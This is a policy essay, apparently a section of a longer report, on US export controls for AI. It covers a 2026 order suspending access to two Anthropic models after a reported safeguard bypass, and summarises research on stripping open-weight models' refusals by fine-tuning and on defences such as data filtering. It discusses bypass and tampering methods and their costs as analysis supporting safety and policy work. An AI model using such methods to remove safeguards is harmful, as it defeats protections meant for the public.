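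Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, without downloading the weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. A hosting company can close a user's account, which should work reasonably well against careless or unskilled users. An attacker who expects to be noticed will download the weights instead.

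Export law can also apply again if someone adapts a published model and keeps the result private. Suppose an American programmer trains an open-weight model to break into industrial control systems and offers the new weights to a foreign client. The exclusion doesn't cover the sale because the new weights are unpublished, so whether the sale is legal can again depend on what the seller knows about the buyer. If the programmer posts the new weights for free, the exclusion covers them too.

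The rules on US persons still apply after publication because they regulate help with a forbidden use, not the item itself. CSET points to a related rule in the State Department's arms regulations, which requires Americans to get authorisation before helping foreigners develop weapons, even if all the technology involved is uncontrolled. In December 2022 Congress also let BIS restrict Americans' support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service. CSET suggests this power could be useful if officials can't define technical thresholds for AI.

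CSET is a little too confident that controls on people's activities raise no prior-restraint problem, since help often consists of talking. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on training and advising terrorist groups as a restriction on speech, though it upheld the ban. A narrow rule against knowingly helping with weapons would probably survive too. But it can't reach a foreigner who needs no American help, which is a larger limitation than the speech problem.

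Controls on a model's answers have the same limitation. According to another Just Security article, the EAR can control technical information whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute and an arms export specialist tested whether publicly available models could produce information that the arms regulations would control, and the article concludes that the concern is real. An American may need a licence to email such an answer abroad, but someone abroad who runs the model on their own computer gets the answer without anyone exporting it.

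### Are model weights speech?

Controls on an open-weight model are most effective before publication, which is also when the First Amendment matters most. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

The argument against treating weights as speech is that people don't use them to communicate. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers read it, but nobody reads weights. A trillion weights, printed 1,000 to a page, would fill two million 500-page books. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. The appeals court in Washington has also upheld limits on distributing software. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), an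 opinion by Judge Pillard, it rejected a broad challenge to the ban on distributing tools that defeat copyright protection. The plaintiffs, a computer science professor and an inventor, had dropped their narrower claims and asked the court to strike down the entire law.

Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, dismisses Rozenshtein's position as "poppycock" and predicts that people will print weights on T-shirts, as protesters did with encryption code in the 1990s. A better argument for Muffett's side is that people use models to write, and to find and receive information, so a restriction on weights may restrict speech even if the weights themselves express nothing. Similarly, a ban on printing presses would violate the First Amendment even though a press is only a machine. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026)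 defends a premise of this argument, that a model's output is protected speech, against a judge who doubted it.

The first argument seems stronger on whether weights are speech in themselves, but the printing press argument doesn't depend on that. A court could well take the Sixth Circuit's middle course, recognising some protection while letting the government regulate what the software does. It would then usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, finds that courts applying this test now often demand evidence, weigh the burden on speech and ask whether a less restrictive measure would work about as well, though some lawyers regard the test as a formality. The government would probably need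 test results showing that a particular model adds to a particular danger, and a training compute figure would be weak evidence of that.

A licensing system would also need fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case. The court also had to rule promptly. The Ninth Circuit panel faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards. For AI, officials might have 30 days to test a model against published criteria, such as how much it helps a beginner with a named task. To block the release, they would have to persuade a judge that the model failed those criteria, so they couldn't refuse a licence just because the model was large or its developer unpopular.

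Supporters of licensing can reply that this puts too much of the risk on the public. Courts dislike prior restraints partly because the government can usually punish harmful speech afterwards, but punishing a developer doesn't undo the release of a model's weights. In 1979 a federal judge accepted a similar argument and temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much of the same information. A court order against publishing a model could become pointless just as quickly if another developer released a comparable one.

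## Is using a hosted model an export?

A provider that hosts its model keeps the weights, so it doesn't create public copies that nobody can recall. But export law covers only exports, and it is not obvious that a provider exports anything when its server in Virginia answers a question from a person in Lyon. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if such use were an export, and required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models.

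### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI that directed agencies to develop classified tests and a voluntary arrangement for evaluating the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

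Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public about a week later. The government intervened three days after the release, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations to test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

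Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites the Wall Street Journal's version, in which Jassy raised concerns with the White House. There is no public record of the findings or the conversations, so this part depends on press reports.

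Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5, and it treated access by a foreign person as one of those acts. The EAR broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States.

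Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Anthropic could now let the organisations named in an annex use the model, along with their foreign employees and its own. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

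Rasser reported in July that the public could use Fable 5 again from 30 June. A headline in the legal news service Law360 also refers to the embargo as lifted.

### A military-intelligence clause for every foreigner

Commerce cited two legal grounds for the order. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute that authorises the EAR. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which provides for is-informed letters under the clause on military-intelligence uses and users.

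Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section 744.22 odd. The section concerns particular kinds of user in a defined set of countries, but the order applied to all foreign persons. It therefore covered a dentist in Toronto who wanted help with a newsletter as well as an officer of Russia's GRU. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve.

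Is-informed letters about chips usually concern specific counterparties. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

Commerce has a partial defence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. Commerce could add that a restriction limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account with a Canadian address and somebody else's payment card. But country restrictions on almost anything sold online can be evaded this way. If that were enough to justify a worldwide order, the section's list of countries would hardly limit BIS.

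The statutory ground fits a worldwide order better, because it isn't limited to military-intelligence users in particular countries. But it authorises controls on technology, so Commerce would have to identify what technology a foreign user receives. The candidates are the model's weights, access to the running model, and the answers it produces.

### The weights

Weights are the easiest of these to treat as technology. Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If Anthropic gives a French engineer in California a copy of its weights, it has probably exported them to France, even if the engineer never leaves the state.

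Using a hosted model is hard to classify as an export because customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control law, but a control on them would not apply to ordinary users. He notes that it would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

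Companies can manage the risk from employees without excluding them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence firms already use. For an AI company, the plan would include screening staff, restricting access to models and logging their use. These controls matter because internal models can be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards.

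The order named the models themselves, not just their weights. Mayer Brown writes that this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce did not rely on entry 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights, which would not have restricted use through an API.

### Access to the running model

If the weights stay on the server, using the model might itself be an export. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggest it is not, because they left cloud computing outside the EAR when no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in late June 2026.

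*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that a company could host commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided that they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 through an app seems to meet these conditions, unless the model's answers are controlled technology.

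The meaning of "release" also weakens Commerce's case. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Even seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release. A Fable 5 user sees a text box and an answer, and learns nothing directly about the model's weights or design.

Harvard Law Review anticipates a reply based on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. Commerce might argue that if enough answers can reproduce a model's skills, access to the model amounts to a release of it.

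The journal compares the situation to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is mostly unintelligible to people. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work. The deemed export rule still covers source code and excludes object code, so the possibility of reconstruction alone doesn't make a transfer a release.

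That comparison is persuasive, though not conclusive. Object code can be hard to reverse engineer, while distillation is an established way to train models, and a court might care about that practical difference. But even a court that accepted the distillation argument would have trouble justifying the order's breadth. Distillation takes very many questions, so the argument supports limits on heavy users or suspected copying, but gives little reason to stop the dentist in Toronto from asking a single question.

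Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler of New York, told colleagues that existing controls on physical exports don't apply to remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026. It had gone no further as of 16 November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

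Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it used in June. This is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The bill would settle whether BIS can control remote access, but BIS would still have to establish that a particular model is a controlled item.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips doesn't settle the matter either. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached the licence requirement to the supply of chips, so it could restrict the rental of computing power without claiming that each rental session is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access but doesn't entirely overturn it.

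### The answers as technology

The third possibility is that Anthropic exports its models' answers, since the EAR can control technical information even if a machine wrote it. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers some model outputs, such as information that would help an adversary build cyberattack tools. This theory also avoids the problem with "release", because the user clearly receives the answer.

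The Law Reform Institute's test gives some evidence that models can produce controlled information. It covered models from four leading US developers and several categories of weapon and military equipment on the US Munitions List, which sets out what the arms regulations control. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get round the safeguards, so a determined user would probably have obtained more.

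The test has several limits, most of which Just Security acknowledges:

- It was a proof of concept, so it gives no measure of how often the models produce such information.
- Nobody built anything from the answers to find out whether they were accurate.
- The institute has not disclosed the categories, to avoid giving others a guide, which also makes the result hard to check.
- It concerned the State Department's arms regulations. The Commerce Department's rules define controlled information in a similar way but have a broader exclusion for published material.

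The last limit matters most for the June order. Much of what a model writes repeats material from public websites, which the EAR mostly do not cover. Just Security replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something no source contained, and that an answer sent to one person is not a publication. Both points seem right, but how they apply has to be decided for each answer. A request for a well-known formula and a request for a new design could have very different legal results, even with the same model.

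If some of a closed model's answers are exports, Just Security suggests that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, because that company chooses the safeguards and decides who can use the model. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning that the government doesn't have to prove fault, so a company might be liable even when a user has tricked its model.

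Export controls on a hosted model's answers would be very difficult to comply with. An expert can need hours to decide whether a document is controlled, but a model answers in seconds. The requirements can also depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia.

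To base its order on the models' answers, Commerce would have had to identify the controlled items that the answers help people make or use. It could then have required a licence for those answers and left the models available for everything else. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic didn't identify any such items or limit its restrictions to such answers. Harvard Law Review adds that nobody has received an answer that the model hasn't yet written, so a ban on all access again restricts only potential access to technology.

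The journal also suggests that the published exclusion, which covers widely disseminated software, might exempt Anthropic. This is less convincing, because the exclusion is about software that people have received in a form they can pass on. Anthropic had let millions of people use Fable 5 but had not given any of them a copy.

Each theory explains part of the order. Weights are technology, but only employees could receive them. Customers received access, which BIS had long treated as a service. Some answers may be controlled technology, though most of them surely aren't. On the existing rules, the better view is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export, although a particular answer might be.

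### What did the bypass prove?

The factual dispute was as unsettled as the legal one. Officials released almost no evidence, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks presented the order as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

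Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown Anthropic a bypass that led to a harmful result. Its statement, issued on the day of the order, doesn't address the alleged refusal.

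Anthropic also distinguished narrow bypasses, which get a model to help in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which remove the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It said no tester had found a universal bypass for Fable 5, but it expected that someone eventually would. Its strategy was to make universal bypasses very hard to find and to detect attacks quickly, and it had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to support this.

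Reddie, who directs a security research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, supports part of this argument. He thinks developers cannot yet build a model that nobody can misuse or bypass, and that layered defences that make harm more difficult to cause are more realistic. If one narrow bypass were enough to justify a shutdown, few providers could keep a capable model on the market.

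But the demonstration doesn't prove that the bypass was harmless. Testers often choose minor or known flaws because they can demonstrate them safely. The same technique might also have worked for a more dangerous request, so a modest demonstration gives only a lower bound on what the bypass makes possible. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is similarly limited, because it shows that GPT-5.5 could find these particular flaws but not that it could match Fable 5 on harder ones.

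There is even less public evidence for the claim about a cyber weapon. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, writes that the bypass was said to make it possible to find unknown flaws and write working attack code, which would be serious if true. But Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, said in late July that it was unclear whether any third party had validated the findings. An independent tester with access to the model and the technique could probably have settled much of the dispute in a few days.

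Amazon's role doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe. Rasser calls it a competitor of Anthropic, which might give it a reason to exaggerate. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon stood to lose from the shutdown.

Others suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, so it is hard to explain the order by those skills alone. Singling out Fable 5 would make more sense if officials were worried mainly about its safeguards, but they haven't published a comparison with other models' safeguards.

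Several outside specialists criticised the order on practical grounds. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, found it "baffling" that officials would loosen controls on chips for China while cutting off allies, some of whom were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The security expert Katie Moussouris was among those who thought the order would hurt defenders, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, said Anthropic had brought this on itself through fearmongering.

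The public evidence indicates that someone had found a real bypass, but it doesn't show that the bypass justified a worldwide shutdown. The government may have had better evidence, but the second letter contained none of it.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

A court nearly had to decide some of these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said that each day without the model made it less able to survive.

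Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce the power it had used. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, the Supreme Court used that doctrine in February 2026 to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

The complaint also addressed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many US sanctions. It would have been a more natural basis for restricting a service, since the Treasury already uses it to bar certain cloud services to Russia. However, it exempts "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. Commerce hadn't relied on the Act, and Harvard Law Review questions whether the Treasury's approach to cloud services can simply be carried over to the EAR, which rest on a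 different statute.

Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never ruled on the merits, so Commerce could try the same theory again. The next provider to receive such a letter would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between shutting down at once and risking penalties while it waits for a judge.

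### An end-use tool without an end use

In most catch-all cases, officials start with a buyer or purpose they distrust and restrict an item that could otherwise be exported freely. The dairy pump, for example, was the same in the sale that needed a licence as in the one that didn't. In June, officials started with the item instead, judging that Fable 5 was dangerous without its safeguards and that the safeguards were too weak. They then restricted every foreign user without identifying any as suspicious.

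This was in effect a judgement about capability, of the kind that officials normally make with a control list. A rocket manufacturer can look up the payload and range that put its product on the list. Commerce published no comparable standard for how much a bypass must unlock, how reliably it must work or how far the result must exceed what other models offer. If Anthropic had blocked the technique and testers had found another narrow one a week later, neither side would have had a rule for deciding whether the licence requirement should continue.

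The second letter was closer to ordinary export control. Lutnick referred to appropriate safeguards without defining them, but the exemption listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5. An official can investigate a power company or a bank on such a list. This approach is much less suitable for a consumer model such as Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

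Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The company's complaint in June was that Commerce had used such a power without a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

Mayer Brown suggests a remedy within existing export law. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under its temporary list classification, as it did in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. All developers would then face the same threshold. But BIS would have to find features that distinguish a dangerous general-purpose model from a useful one, which it has not yet managed to do.

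Rasser wants Congress to create a separate review agency with emergency powers. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim, could then order temporary measures, and would have to issue a written finding within 30 days. A narrow bypass of a model's safeguards might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring, while a bypass that exposed a high-risk capability would justify temporary restrictions on access.

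This would have given the government options in June besides doing nothing or shutting off two models worldwide. It would also have made officials commit to a finding that others could challenge. But Rasser's categories, such as "moderate misuse uplift", still need definitions. To apply them, the agency would have to measure what a user can do after getting past the safeguards, and how much skill, time and money that takes.

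## How much work does it take to turn an open-weight model to harm?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough further training on enough data. The developer can at best increase the work required. Executive Order 14110 covered models that "could be easily modified" for dangerous tasks but never defined "easily". An evaluator can replace that word with an estimate of how much work the modification takes.

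### Adaptation cost

A model's adaptation effort is the least money, data, skill and time a given actor needs to bring the model to a specified level of performance on a particular harmful task. Money includes spending on computing power, which most people can rent.

Suppose a developer publishes a model that can write attack code but refuses to. A criminal who has never trained a model may need only an evening to find and download a copy that somebody else has altered so that it no longer refuses. If the criminal wants to break into a small office network, and the original model was good enough for that, the copy needs no further work. Breaking into a power station's control system may be beyond the model. The criminal might then never make it capable enough, while a state laboratory might do so in six months with a few million dollars.

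The work needed to adapt a model is therefore better described by a curve for each actor and task than by a single number, which can mislead. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots similar curves for attacks that use only prompts, comparing a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. Under one type of attack, the safety-trained version was harder to break only when the attacker's computing power exceeded a certain level. The ordinary model was harder to break when the attacker had little computing power, so a test at a single level could have ranked either model as more resistant.

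The idea of raising this cost on purpose goes back at least to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to publish models that are useful for ordinary work but so awkward to adapt to a chosen harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They measured success against a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, in two ways:

- **Data.** Give the attacker n training examples. The released model's advantage is the best score the attacker can reach by adapting it, minus the best score from random weights. If 100 examples give 80 percent with the released model and 55 percent from scratch, the advantage is 25 points.
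- **Computing power.** Fix a level of performance, p. The advantage is the amount of computation needed to reach p from scratch, minus the amount needed when starting from the released model.

A perfect defence would bring both advantages down to zero for the harmful task and leave them large for everything else.

The researchers' experiment tested only the data measure, on a tiny language model and a set of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker adapting the model to the blocked task, then changed the weights to make that adaptation fail. An attacker who could then try 50 combinations of training settings did about as well starting from random weights as from the protected model. The protected model could still identify professions.

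Henderson and colleagues doubted that export controls could do this job. For example, someone had already shown how to use free software alone to adapt a general-purpose image model to the work covered by the 2020 control on satellite-image programs.

### Removing refusals

Someone who modifies a model may be removing its refusals, which exposes abilities it already has, or adding an ability it lacked. These take very different amounts of work, and a test that doesn't distinguish between them can make a model look much more or much less adaptable than it is.

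Removing a model's refusals takes little work. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each pairing of model and method, they searched through 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied with harmful requests.

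Every model, including five that researchers had hardened, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. In early tests on larger models, 64 training examples were enough to bring a model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and one with 70 billion to 0.93.

These results are more worrying because of the limit on how much knowledge a model could lose. Without that limit, the setting that produced the highest harm score for one model also cut its general test score from 59 to 18 percent. That model would comply with almost anything but be little help with a difficult task. Even with the limit, the grader gives higher scores to answers that sound convincing, and a convincing answer about chemistry can still be wrong. The scores are therefore a better measure of lost refusals than of danger.

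Some of the hardened models resisted a weak attacker. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of the training data harmful, one carefully tuned defence cut a model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every defence they tuned this way left the score at 0.82 or higher. An attacker who has to hide harmful examples from a provider that sells further training as a service might face something like the weaker conditions, but an attacker training a downloaded model doesn't have to hide anything.

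Defences against harmful fine-tuning have performed poorly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the most resistant last a few hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *TamperBench*, for example, one hardened model resisted attack somewhat better than the others, but its general test score before any attack was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the unprotected version.

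The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and it treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Those limits apply to people who have to remove the safeguards themselves, but once a good altered copy is online, everyone else can simply download it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

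Refusals can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless material weakened them too, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less guarded. For an open-weight model, an evaluator can reasonably assume that removing refusals takes almost no effort and begin by testing the model without them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Adding an ability takes more work. The most thorough public attempt to measure how far an attacker could get is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). While OpenAI was deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025, the researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

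"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" defines its attacker unusually clearly, as a team that has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The study compares the released model with one version that had only lost its refusals and with others that had additional training in biology or hacking. This comparison shows how much of any change comes from abilities the model already had and how much from the additional training.

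Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks.

In biology, the fully adapted model improved a great deal on several tests. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the adapted model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and to web browsing. The adapted model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

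The hacking results were different. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, neither the original model nor the adapted one ever succeeded without hints.

The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove in this case. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, giving up on promising approaches and struggling with its tools, rather than from weak security skills, and training on a few hundred more puzzles didn't fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. An attacker searching a copy of some software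 for flaws can tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't.

OpenAI compared the results with its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the adapted model did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking. The adapted model mostly scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was also below High.

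This is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do in 2025, with some reservations. OpenAI ran the test on a model it wanted to release, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, took part in some of the biology evaluations. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple and they didn't try restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. The result also applies to only one model. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and models have improved greatly since.

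Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported training it adversarially before release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If an attacker can easily expose what a model has learned, a developer can try to keep it from learning the dangerous part. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents that seemed relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main stage of training.

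The researchers measured what the models had learned with harmless public questions on subjects close to bioweapons. On the original multiple-choice test, a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made another version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge had not noticeably declined.

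To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. Unrelated training quickly undid that suppression but had no effect on the filtered models.

Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues say an attacker who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

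The researchers think data may be the main obstacle. The team that created the questions and documents for this kind of test, which cover several hazardous fields, reported spending more than $200,000. On these figures, an attacker's data could cost up to 2,000 times as much as the computing. Data on actual weapons could be harder to collect, because only experts can recognise what is correct. However, the researchers in this experiment didn't have to pay for their documents, since someone else had already collected them. A data set is as easy to copy as a model, so perhaps only the first group that needs one would have to pay so much.

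Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing facts if the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly when they had only the question, but answered well when the prompt also included the summary. Another defence, which scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, prevented it from using the summaries, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

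How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who has found the right paper can read it without a model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so the model may add little. But a beginner may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. Human experts search for such material better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that models with expert knowledge also search better than models without it. If so, a filtered model would have a lasting handicap. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

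In export control terms, filtering is an attempt to find the "required" part of a body of knowledge and leave it out before training combines everything in one set of weights. It should work best where the dangerous facts are specialised and appear in relatively few documents. Hacking is a much harder case because attackers and maintainers need mostly the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem.

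A partial filter may also achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology.

### Twenty times more expensive, and still cheap

The best results of 2026 come from intervening during the original training. These studies use medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models that researchers can afford to train repeatedly are too small to have dangerous abilities.

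Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so they could keep the harmless parts of a page that mentions medicine in passing. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The model scored close to chance on medical exam questions but did about as well as it would have without filtering on subjects far from medicine.

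They also measured how much further training an attacker would need to make the filtered model match an unfiltered one on medical text. It took 13 times as many tokens as for a model that had learned medicine normally and then had the knowledge suppressed.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of a model's training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they used some of those documents for a step that made the model worse at predicting them. A model with about 1 billion weights trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, so the added suppression made the attack about 20 times as long. For their smallest model, it made the attack only three times as long.

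That is a large relative gain, but the attack still takes very little compute. At six operations per weight per token, the longer attack needs roughly 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which an Nvidia H100 running at full speed could do in about 13 seconds. Real training is slower, and the token count leaves out the work of finding good settings. But every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed, including their own, which failed after the attacker had used 0.010 percent as many tokens as the original training. *Self-Destructing Models* sets the standard that an attacker should prefer to start from scratch, and Glarou and Jaggi's defence falls far short of it.

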